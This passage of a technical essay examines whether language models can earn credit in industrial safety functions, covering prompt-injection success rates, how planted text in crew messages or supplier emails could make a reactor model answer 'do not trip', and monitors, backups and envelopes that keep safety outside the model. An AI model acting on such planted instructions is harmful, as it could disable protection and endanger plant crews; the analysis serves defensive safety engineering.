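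These figures exclude an additional safeguard that checks incoming material for planted instructions. With it, the stronger attacker's success rate fell to 18.21 per cent for Opus 5 and 12.80 per cent for Fable 5.1. Another filter sent many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the Fable 5.1 test, the stronger attacker's successes all came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but those 2,826 requests are not a random sample because the filter selected them. Opus 5 and Fable 5 failed on some requests they answered themselves.

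Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test but not a realistic opponent, because the attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to a test of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which used scenarios from Gray Swan's competition that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of them, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers.

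How often manipulation succeeds also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts to manipulate it in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

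Success rates also differ between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks by GPT-Red, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on average. Days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a perfect score of 1.000 for an updated version of Sol against known attacks hidden in the output of connected tools. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, the successor model, resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. The indirect figures are the relevant ones for the reactor's model, because it would read messages and log entries as material to process.

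The best results came from browser tests. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the result would only support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 2.3 per cent of such attacks would succeed, and attackers don't choose at random. In a similar test of Fable 5.1 with full safeguards, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios, but the attacks had been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

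Models are clearly becoming harder to manipulate, but none of these percentages can serve as a PFD. The tests used general assistants with many possible actions, whereas the reactor's model would have one task and two permitted answers. That narrowness would prevent most kinds of misuse, but not the one that matters here, changing "trip" to "do not trip".

### What the standards require

IEC 61508 requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis. According to BSI's copy of the draft scope for the third edition, this analysis covers all relevant phases of the safety lifecycle. If a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat, developers must also take protective measures in each of those phases. The standard does not specify these measures, but refers to the IEC 62443 series for industrial security and to IEC TR 63069 for coordinating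 safety with security.

This division works well for the pressure trip. The safety engineers show that the program acts correctly on its inputs, and the security engineers prevent outsiders from changing the program or its signals. The four security levels in IEC 62443 rank the skill and resources of the attacker that a system must withstand. They do not give a failure probability, so they cannot supply the value of a or s in the formula above.

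The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. The first disrupts the software itself, for example by overflowing the memory set aside for an input, and existing security standards cover it. The second makes a learned model calculate a wrong answer while the software runs normally. TR 5469 describes existing standards for conventional systems as insufficient for this second kind.

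The report lists several countermeasures, including training the model on examples of attacks, cleaning its inputs and combining several models, but it cites cases where input cleaning failed and others where combining models failed. It also recommends a supervision function that takes over when it detects a safety problem. The appropriate level of protection depends on the surrounding system and on who could attack whom. The designer may sometimes omit protection if the only possible victims are the possible attackers. The reactor's owner could not use this exception, because a rupture would endanger the whole crew.

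### Can access control turn this into ordinary security?

The owner could allow only the crew on shift to write to the model, require a digital signature on each message, and keep the model on a separate network. A signature shows which account sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. These measures would exclude most outsiders. An attacker would then need a crew member's help or access to a crew member's account. A malicious insider could also sabotage a conventional trip.

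Each measure has to hold against capable attackers, though. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review. Its builders had not planted a route for an attacker, but both models found one and solved the exercise. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and a company network is not a physically isolated plant network. Still, the result suggests that a design review and a firewall are weak grounds for assuming that attackers cannot reach the model.

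Signatures also identify who sent a message, not who wrote its text. A technician may in good faith sign a message that contains a paragraph copied from a supplier's email. The owner could forbid pasted text and limit messages to a few typed sentences, which would give outsiders little chance to get their own words into the log.

TR 5469 notes that security measures can also interfere with safety. If a technician's signing key expired overnight, the system might discard the technician's report of lost cooling. The owner therefore needs different rules for warnings and reassurances, and could let an unsigned warning trip the reactor while ignoring an unsigned reassurance. This resembles a rule that David C takes from an online discussion, that a model processing somebody's text has no more authority than that person. Most plants would let any crew member stop a dangerous process but would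 not let just anyone cancel a shutdown.

The model could also read each message separately, so that a reassurance in one message could not cancel a report in another. It would then lose the context of earlier messages.

Honest text could still mislead the model. A technician might write "cooling's back" about a different reactor. During a test, a supervisor might write "ignore the low-flow alarms until we're finished", a normal instruction to colleagues that could make the model ignore a real failure an hour later. Nobody writes these messages to cause harm, so they occur at some ordinary rate, and the owner can include them in the statistical tests.

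Good access control could therefore turn most of the problem back into one that testing can address. Any resulting PFD would be valid only while the access controls remained effective. The safety case would have to list those controls as conditions of use, and a stolen account or a new network connection would be a reason to withdraw the model's credit until someone had investigated.

### Operators can be deceived too

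A defender of the model could point out that human operators also believe false messages, yet analysts still give them some credit. This comparison is fair when the message is a plausible lie from a trusted colleague. An operator who reads that the cooling has returned may well believe it, and a signature on the message helps neither the operator nor the model if the signer is lying.

The comparison with a human operator is weaker for text that works as an instruction to the model. An operator knows that a strange sentence in a supplier's email has no authority over the reactor. An operator in doubt can also call the technician or look at the flow meter, while the model reading the messages has only the text.

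The comparison with human operators fails most clearly when many plants use the same model. Suppose a thousand plants each have an operator with a 5 per cent chance of believing a certain false message. If the operators judge independently, the message will deceive about 50 of them. If all the plants use identical copies of a model with identical instructions, the message will deceive either all of the copies or none. Anthropic makes the same point about email, where one message sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every assistant that summarises it. An operator who has been deceived can also warn the others, but a frozen model will respond the same way until someone changes it.

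Identical copies also let an attacker practise. David C advises owners to watch for failed attempts, because attackers usually have to refine their method. But if the owner uses an open-weight model to keep the version fixed, an attacker can download the same model and refine the method privately. The owner might then see only the successful attempt. Keeping the instructions and any additional training secret would make the attacker's practice less accurate.

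Using different models at different plants would help less than it seems. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, although 95 successful attacks on one model, Qwen, worked on none of the proprietary models. Shade also learned on earlier Claude models and then succeeded against later ones. A company that installed the same model at forty plants would have to treat a successful manipulation at one plant as a possible failure at all forty, and plan to disconnect the model everywhere as soon as it discovered the first manipulation.

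## Which designs keep the safety function outside the model?

No message can affect a pressure trip that reads only its own sensor. The reactor's owner could therefore keep that trip, give a language model other work in the plant, and claim no risk reduction for the model. Plant owners already treat ordinary control systems this way, leaving them uncertified for safety because a separate safety function acts when they fail.

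These designs matter more now that general-purpose models can control machines that move. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing and running code. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages around it, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack. Real robots are harder to control. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), two language models rank above every dedicated robot controller, yet the better one finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on real robots. A company may tolerate failed tasks, but it needs something other than the model to keep the robot from hitting people.

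A language model also seldom moves a robot's joints itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The models did much better when they sent a separate, trained controller directions for where to go. Neither the model nor the controller is certified in such a robot, so the protective part has to respond to what the robot does, whichever program caused it.

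Designers have five main ways to keep the safety function outside the model. The table's examples are the reactor and an invented warehouse robot that a language model steers between the shelves.

| Design | What the protective part reads | What it decides | Safe state | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trip | Its own pressure sensor | Whether the pressure has passed a fixed limit | Feed shut, vent open | The whole trip, at the SIL that the demand rate requires |
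| Runtime monitor with backup controller | The robot's speed and its distance from obstacles | Whether the backup can still stop the robot in time | Robot stopped by the backup | Sensors, monitor, switch, backup and brakes |
| Safe envelope | The same measurements and the model's command | The largest command that is still safe | Robot slowed or stopped | Sensors, supervisor and brakes |
| Permitted-action list | The requested action and the state of the plant | Whether the plant may take that action now | Plant unchanged, if that is safe | The checking program and its sensors, if the analysis relies on them |
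| Separation | Nothing from the model | Nothing about the model | Whatever the undisturbed safety function provides | The mechanism that separates the two |

### An independent trip, and the demands on it

Suppose the model runs the reactor by reading the recipe and the laboratory results and setting the feed and the cooling water. The pressure trip stays as it was. It is a SIL 2 trip, and at 0.1 demands a year its permitted PFD of 0.005 lets through 0.0005 demands a year. If the model makes mistakes that raise the number of demands to 0.8 a year, the permitted PFD becomes

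0.0005 / 0.8 = 0.000625.

The trip must now reduce the risk by a factor of 1,600 and meet SIL 3, although nobody has changed the trip or given the model a safety function. This indirect effect on the trip puts the model at usage level C in TR 5469.

Upgrading the trip to SIL 3 would be expensive. The single-channel hardware described earlier has an average PFD of 0.0044 when tested yearly. Testing it every seven weeks would bring the PFD below 0.000625, but SIL 3 would also require three of the pressure sensors described earlier, or two with better diagnostics, and software with a systematic capability of 3. The owner might do better to restrict how far the model can move the valves, because the trip can remain at SIL 2 if there are no more than 0.5 demands on it a year.

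Showing that the model places fewer than 0.5 demands a year on the trip is much easier than showing that it reads every message correctly, because each demand leaves a record and the trip protects the vessel while the owner gathers evidence. Six reactor-years without a demand would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence, and ten similar reactors could accumulate that experience in about seven months. Until then, the owner should assume a higher rate. IEC 61511 does not allow analysts to assume that an uncertified control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about 0.09 times a year, so even an excellent model couldn't reduce the requirement on the trip by much.

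The calculation assumes that the model and the trip use separate sensors. If they shared one, a falsely low reading could cause the model to overfeed the reactor and also prevent the trip from detecting the rising pressure. The sensor in the earlier example has 0.3 dangerous, undetected failures per million hours, or about 0.0026 a year. If each one led to overfeeding, only the relief valve would be left to protect the vessel, which would rupture 0.000026 times a year, five times the tolerable frequency. A second sensor for the model costs little by comparison.

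The trip must also be fast enough for the worst command the model can give. An operator would rarely open the feed fully with the cooling off, but a model might do so by mistake or because an attacker manipulated it. If the pressure would then rise faster than the valves can respond, the designer could fit a mechanical stop that keeps the feed valve from opening all the way. An attacker who manipulates this model can cause demands on the trip but cannot prevent it from acting. To limit repeated attacks, each trip should disconnect the model until somebody has found the cause.

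### A runtime monitor with a backup controller

A trip suits a reactor because shutting down is an acceptable response to almost any fault. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, and a warehouse robot that stopped completely whenever there was doubt would be useless. Instead of shutting the system down, the Simplex architecture uses a monitor to switch between an untrusted high-performance controller and a simple, safe one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and they must design a new switching rule for each use.

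The rule depends on what the backup can still achieve. Suppose the warehouse robot travels at 2 metres a second, its monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and it then slows by 2 metres a second every second. It needs

2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.4 metres

to stop. The monitor must hand over to the backup before the nearest shelf is 1.4 metres away, with some margin for measurement error. If it waited until the robot was about to touch the shelf, the backup would be correct but useless.

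On a wet floor, the robot might slow by only 0.5 metres per second every second and need 4.4 metres to stop. A single fixed rule would always have to assume a wet floor, and would constantly interrupt the model in narrow aisles. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. A region of attraction is the set of states from which a backup controller can still bring the machine back to safety. The method constructs this region during operation to suit the current conditions, and can switch between several backup controllers. In tests, it maintained safety when faults were deliberately introduced, including with a main controller that had learned by imitation. But the estimate of the conditions then becomes part of the safety function, because a robot that classifies a wet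 floor as dry will brake three metres too late.

The aviation version is *F3269*, a standard practice from ASTM, an American standards organisation. It describes a safety monitor that "disengages the complex function and initiates a recovery function" (ASTM, 2021) when the complex function behaves incorrectly or drives the aircraft towards an unsafe state. The standard includes worked examples for a system that avoids collisions with the ground and for a machine-learning autopilot.

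Military aircraft already carry a ground-collision system of this kind. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) describes how the system warns the pilot of an imminent impact and takes control if the pilot does not respond. Like a language model, the pilot cannot be verified mathematically. The system can still guard against the pilot's failures because it needs only the aircraft's position, its motion and a map of the terrain, and does not have to predict why the pilot might fail.

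Brat and Pai, writing for NASA, list the requirements for such a system. The monitor must detect a violation before it happens, and its assurance must match the worst consequence it is meant to prevent. The backup must work from every state in which it could take over. Whatever causes the main controller to fail must not disable the monitor or the backup, and switching between the controllers must not make the machine unstable. In IEC 61508 terms, the sensors, monitor, switch, backup and brakes together form one safety function. If the warehouse robot triggers that function several times a shift, its target is a PFH instead of a PFD.

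Sources disagree about what a developer must still show about the uncertified controller. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during design. Brat and Pai would still require the usual assurance, because the controller and its monitor could interact dangerously and a better controller adds a further defence. That requirement would nearly rule out a language model, because its developer cannot complete the usual assurance. IEC 61508 is closer to ASTM. It allows an uncertified controller outside the safety function, but the analysis must count the demands the controller places on that function.

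*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to controllers built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. The model may act only while the monitor permits it. The verified backup need not do the job as well as the model does, and for the warehouse robot it is enough to stop beside a shelf.

### Safe envelopes, and the Fraunhofer IKS robot

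A supervisor can also leave the model in control and reduce any command that exceeds a safe limit. If the robot is 1 metre from a shelf and the model requests 2 metres a second, the supervisor could allow 1.6, a speed from which the robot can stop in 0.96 metres.

The limit has to depend on the machine's condition as well as on the command, because a heavy robot does not slow down the moment it receives a lower number. TR 5469 suggests barrier functions for this. A barrier function gives each condition a number that is positive where the machine is safe, and the supervisor permits only commands that will keep the number positive. For the robot on a dry floor, with distance d and speed v, it could be

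d − 0.2v − v² / 4.

This is the distance to the shelf minus the robot's stopping distance. When the robot is 1 metre from the shelf and moving at 1.6 metres a second, the difference is 0.04 metres, so the robot is just inside the envelope.

TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too tight, the machine's behaviour mostly reflects the limiter, and there is little point in using a learned controller. It also warns that barrier functions are usually conservative and do not steer the machine back towards safer conditions, so a designer may still want a backup controller that does. Jäger and colleagues add that such filters can cause chattering, in which corrections start and stop in quick succession.

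*Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes an envelope that Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, designed for Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. In a simulation, a robot arm had to move a cube to a target while a worker entered the shared workspace in various ways. The arm's motion planner had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and there was no guarantee about its output. The researchers started from a list of general AI risk factors, identified which applied to this robot, and added measures to protect, monitor and check the planner while it ran.

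They then simulated 10,000 scenarios. Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and combining them raised it further, which suggests that they caught different faults. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely by itself. The researchers judged the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

Fraunhofer IKS describes the result as a reliable subsystem built around an unreliable AI function. The simulation supports only the weaker claim that the envelope makes the robot safer. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, this would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than 3 in 10,000 such scenarios end badly. If a worker entered the workspace 20 times in an eight-hour shift, that limit would allow up to 0.00075 dangerous events an hour, 75 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To certify the envelope, its developers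 would have to build its sensors and software to the required integrity level, as for any other safety function. They could do this for the envelope, but nobody knows how to do it for the planner.

### Permitted actions and rules about their order

The owner could also give the model a fixed list of actions, such as "add 10 litres of feed" or "increase the cooling", and an ordinary program would reject any other action. This removes most of what a manipulated model could do, and a reviewer can read the whole list.

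But an action that is safe once can be dangerous when repeated. Adding 10 litres is harmless when the vessel is nearly empty and the cooling is on, so the checking program also needs data on the level, the flow of cooling water and how much feed the model has already added. Refusing a request can also be unsafe. If the reaction is heating up and the model keeps requesting the wrong action, refusing those requests leaves the pressure rising. The list may reduce the number of demands on the trip, but it can't replace the trip.

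*ADMITBench* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to evaluate industrial advice from language models. The model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator runs it through a series of checks and records the first failure. The paper states that the benchmark is not a certified protection layer. To claim credit for such checks, a plant would have to develop the evaluator and its sensors as a safety function.

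A fixed list may also make the model less useful. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small company test with a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 25 per cent of the time when it chose from predefined movements, and 90 per cent of the time on a harder task when it used camera images to control the arms more freely. The list may not be the only reason for the difference, because the model received written descriptions instead of images when it chose from the list.

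Rules about the order and timing of actions are more flexible than a list. An engineer could require that the feed valve open only after cooling water has flowed for 60 seconds, and close within 2 seconds if the flow stops. Runtime verification expresses such rules in formal logic and checks them while the system operates. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes combining runtime verification with language models in two ways. A monitor can check the model's output for forbidden content, violations of safety rules and signs that a violation is coming. A model can also help the monitor, for example by predicting from past driving data that a car will probably brake for a pedestrian near a crossing.

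Ferrando insists that the part that enforces the rules remain formal. If the model's predictions are unreliable, the monitor should discard them and go back to checking what has actually happened. This is sound if the monitor can still act in time without the predictions. But if a monitor needs ten seconds' warning to stop a machine and gets that warning only from the language model, the model is part of the safety function, even if the system diagram shows it outside. Ferrando's paper is a research agenda without experiments, and Ferrando acknowledges that querying a language model may take too long for driving or medical robots.

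### Separation and ASIL decomposition

At usage level D, the model cannot affect the safety function. TR 5469 gives a hypervisor as an example of how to keep the two separate. A hypervisor is a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones and controls how much memory and processor time each may use. It needs evidence as strong as that required for the safety function, because a fault in it could let the model interfere with that function. Running the model on a separate computer is usually easier to justify.

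*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies, recommends sending data from a plant's control network to the AI without giving the AI standing access to that network. It also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, and that AI-enabled processes need a way to revert to ordinary automation or manual control.

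Even with no cable between the model's computer and the trip's, the model can make the trip less reliable if people act on its advice. For example, a model on an office computer that schedules maintenance might postpone the trip's yearly test by a year. That would double the trip's average PFD to 0.0088, above the reactor's original limit of 0.005. The owner could keep this model at level D by setting the test dates outside the schedule it controls.

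Car makers often cannot separate everything, because a vehicle has to combine the outputs of many programs. ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which designers divide a safety requirement between two redundant elements, each able to satisfy it alone, and develop one or both to a lower grade. For example, they may replace one ASIL D requirement with two at ASIL B, with one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A, or with one at ASIL D and one at QM (ordinary quality management). The targets for random hardware failures stay at ASIL D in every case.

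Suppose a car has an ASIL D requirement never to steer into an occupied lane. A language model interprets the driver's spoken request, checks the camera image and sends a lane-change request. A separate program reads the radar and blocks the steering if the lane is occupied. If the radar program meets ASIL D, the model's check can be QM because the safety case does not rely on the model.

This is allowed only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. No single cause may disable both, and a fault in one must not spread to the other. If the designers cannot show this, both elements must meet ASIL D, which the model cannot do. For example, the model and the radar program might share a processor. If a long request to the model occupied the processor for half a second, the radar program could miss its deadline just as the car began to turn. The model would then have disabled the radar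 program without giving a wrong answer about the lane.

In a split between ASIL D and QM, the designers mainly have to protect the certified program from the model, because that program must be able to perform the whole safety function alone. If they split the requirement into two at ASIL B, they would also rely on the model and would have to show that it does not fail in the same situations as the radar program.

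### What an envelope cannot protect against

The designs that intervene all need an unsafe condition that someone can define in measurable quantities, as they can for collisions. Berman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real four-legged robot, and the model treated a small trash can as out of the way because it appeared to the left of a mark on the camera image. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it a couple of metres. A distance sensor and a fixed stopping rule could have prevented this without any improvement in the model.

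A safe state must also exist, and the machine must reach it in time. The warehouse robot stops within 1.4 metres in about 1.2 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers another 1.9 metres in that time, so it has to start braking when the person is 3.3 metres away. In a busy aisle, it would have to drive much more slowly. Reaching a safe state is harder for a humanoid because it has to balance. In a simulation by Berman and colleagues, a humanoid that received no commands collapsed, so cutting the power could drop the robot and its load on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Crouching first would be safer, but the program that keeps the robot balanced while it crouches would then be part of the safety function. If that program is also a trained network, the designer still has the same certification problem.

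The sensors need to be trustworthy too. When Berman and colleagues placed the same kind of robot opposite a glass door, Grok 4.1 Fast saw the target table reflected in the glass and drove the robot at the door until people stopped it. A monitor that relied on the same camera and a similar network could have made the same mistake. A laser scanner can also miss clear glass, because most of its light passes through. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component share its design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces this problem. For the glass door, a designer might add an ultrasonic sensor, or add a contact bumper and limit the robot's speed so that the bumper can stop it harmlessly.

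Some dangers appear only over a longer period. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime filters check the next manoeuvre, for example for collisions, but not whether a high-level command still leaves the vehicle able to finish its journey and avoid restricted areas. A delivery drone could complete each manoeuvre safely and still end up without enough charge to reach a landing place. A supervisor can prevent this by also comparing the remaining charge with the distance to the nearest landing place.

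Such measurements would not stop a home robot from handing a glass of milk to a child with a severe milk allergy. The robot could stay within every limit on speed, force and distance and still harm the child, because the danger depends on who drinks the milk. A better language model might remember the allergy, but the family would then be relying on the model for safety. To avoid that, the designer would have to keep the robot from serving food, or let it carry the glass only to an adult who knows about the allergy.

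## Could a model inside the safety function earn any credit?

Even a small credit for the model could save the reactor's owner an expensive upgrade. If the relief valve fails on one demand in ten instead of one in a hundred, the pressure trip must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. If the message-reading model, as an extra layer, reduced the risk by a factor of ten, the trip would need only a factor of 200 and could stay at SIL 2.

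### A factor of ten, without a SIL

Process plants already give this much credit to equipment that has no SIL. IEC 61511 lets analysts claim a risk reduction factor of up to ten for a protective function in the ordinary control system, such as one that closes the feed valve when the temperature rises. SIL 1 begins just above ten. A company that wants to claim more has to design and manage the control system as a safety system.

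The figures for people are similar. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts the PFD of an operator's action at 0.1 typically and 0.01 at best. Any hardware or software that supports the operator, such as the alarm system, must also meet the integrity level that the claimed PFD requires.

According to Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, an analysis may count the control system at most twice in one accident scenario, and a control system fault that starts the accident counts as one of those times. To earn credit, the protective function must also be independent of the accident's cause and of the other protection layers, and analysts must check for common-cause failures. Ed Marszal of Kenexis stresses that a standby computer does not make a control system redundant in this sense. Similarly, a second copy of the language model would not be redundant, because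 it would misread the same messages as the first.

The model could probably meet the numerical limit. A PFD of 0.1 has to cover the whole chain, but if the crew fails to report lost cooling in time with probability 0.02 and the hardware fails with probability 0.0044, the model may still miss about one report in 13. Testers could support that rate by running 39 realistic reports with no failures. Gaps in the tests also matter less than they would for a model that replaced the pressure trip. Unforeseen wordings that add 0.005 to the PFD would use up that model's whole allowance, but only a twentieth of this one's.

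Manipulation is also easier to tolerate. If the extra layer fails on 5% of ordinary demands and manipulation succeeds half the time, the layer stays within its limit as long as someone attempts manipulation on no more than one demand in nine, and the pressure trip would still protect the vessel.

Independence is harder to achieve. If the analysis already gives the crew credit for answering the cooling alarm, it cannot count the same crew's messages again. The valves are another shared element. Suppose they account for 0.002 of the pressure trip's PFD of 0.005. If the model closes the same valves and the rest of its chain has a PFD of 0.1, both layers fail together on about

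0.002 + 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0023 of demands.

The model would then reduce the risk by a factor of only about two. The owner would have to fit separate valves to get close to a factor of ten.

A more capable model might do more than read messages. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model handled abnormal situations across a whole process while it was running. The model could take only a limited set of verified actions, and conventional control loops kept running beneath it. The paper argues that this contradicts the view that language models are too random to rely on in or above a safety-critical loop. The result shows that a model can make such decisions correctly, but it comes from a benchmark, and nobody has measured how much performance would drop in a real plant. The paper claims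 neither a formal guarantee nor a SIL.

IEC 61511 sets a factor of ten as the maximum credit for control systems, whose failures plants have recorded for decades. An assessor could reasonably ask for more evidence about a language model, or allow it less credit. Even if the assessor accepted the full factor, the model would be an uncertified layer in the plant's risk analysis, not a certified safety function.

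### The model as an adviser

The owner could instead let the model advise the operator who answers the cooling alarm. This would not automatically justify more credit. If the owner claimed a PFD of 0.01 for the operator because of the model's help, the model would become part of the supporting software, which would then need the matching integrity level.

Advice can also make the operator less reliable. Suppose an operator working alone fails to respond to 0.1 of real alarms, and correct advice halves this to 0.05. On 0.05 of real alarms, however, the model wrongly advises that the cooling is fine. If the operator's judgement is unaffected by the wrong advice, the operator and model together fail on

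0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0525 of alarms.

If the operator always accepts the wrong advice, the figure is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975,

and nearly all the benefit is gone. With a model that is wrong twice as often, an operator who always accepts its advice would fail on 0.145 of alarms, which is worse than having no model.

People over-rely on automated advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. An operator during a loss of cooling may face dozens of alarms at once. The 2026 paper adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

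*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two kinds of error that result: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. The reactor's operator could make an error of omission without reading any advice, by assuming that the model would have raised a warning if the cooling had failed.

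Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the advice is much easier than solving the problem alone. The model should therefore direct the operator to something checkable, such as the reading on the cooling-water flow meter, instead of arguing generally that all is well. Over-reliance also falls when people have to decide before they see the advice. At the reactor, the operator could enter "trip" or "do not trip" before the screen shows the model's answer. This takes only a few seconds, and operators have minutes to respond.

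These studies do not give an error rate for a control room. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that measuring over-reliance should become central to research on language models and their deployment. The reactor's owner could measure it by having the model give wrong advice in some drills and counting how often the operators follow it. Without this measurement, the owner has no good reason to assume that the operator and model together do better than the usual 0.1.

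### Authority to trip, but not to prevent a trip

The most dangerous advice is a false reassurance, so the owner could prevent it by giving the model one-way authority. The model could then trip the reactor but could not block, delay or clear a trip.

The wiring can enforce this. The valves stay in their normal positions only while current flows through two switches in series. The pressure trip opens one switch and the model opens the other, so either can shut the plant down. Neither can close the other's switch. After a shutdown, only an authorised person can restart the reactor.

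The pressure trip therefore keeps its PFD of 0.005 even if the model misses every report or an attacker controls all of the model's output. The model must not share the trip's computer or be able to change the trip's pressure limit. The model's misses affect the risk analysis only if the owner claims credit for the model.

The cost is needless shutdowns. If a large site produces 10,000 messages a day and the model wrongly trips on one in 100,000, it will cause

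10,000 × 365 / 100,000 = 36.5,

or about 36 needless shutdowns a year. A crew that writes 100 messages a day would have one about every three years. The value of the design thus depends heavily on how many messages the model reads, and the owner of a large site should filter out irrelevant ones first.

False trips can also reduce safety, because a restart takes the plant through unusual temperatures and flows. If one restart in a million ended in a rupture, 36 restarts a year would cause 0.000036 ruptures a year, seven times the tolerable frequency.

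The owner could give operators two minutes to cancel a trip that the model requests. But the cooling fails only once in ten years, so operators would see about 365 false warnings for every real one. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. Operators who had correctly cancelled hundreds of trips would probably cancel the real one too. The pressure trip would still work, but the model would have interrupted operators for almost no added protection.

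### Two models instead of one

Engineers often improve an unreliable component by adding a second one. Suppose two language models read every message and either can trip the reactor. Each misses a share p of real reports, and a share b of those misses has a cause that affects both models. A simplified formula gives

PFD = bp + ((1 − b)p)².

The first part covers misses with a common cause. The second covers occasions when both models happen to miss the same report for separate reasons. With p = 0.05, the results are:

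| Share of misses with a common cause (b) | PFD of the pair | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 0.0048 | 210 |
| 0.1 | 0.0070 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 39 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 |

If the models failed independently, two mediocre ones would easily meet the reactor's original limit of 0.005. If half their misses had common causes, the pair would still fail about half as often as one model. Adding more models would hardly help, because the common causes alone would still produce a PFD of 0.025.

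To meet the limit of 0.005, b must be below about 0.055. For pressure sensors and similar devices, the method in IEC 61508 gives values of b between 0.01 and 0.1, so such a figure is plausible for hardware. The available evidence suggests that this figure is too optimistic for language models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public set of tests and 71 on another, and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If that holds for crew messages, an owner who buys the two best models will get a lower p but may get a higher b.

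An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model answered wrongly. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most popular one. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did on six others. A mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so some of these questions may provide little evidence about the models.

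None of these figures measures b. They mostly show which wrong answer the models chose, but the reactor's owner needs to know how often both models are wrong at once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer. All 15 models in that study were wrong on 1.6 per cent of the questions. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003 per cent of the questions, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

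In the same study, a majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, often because it looked attractive. The paper concludes that more reliable answers have to come from better models or from giving models source material, not from consensus.

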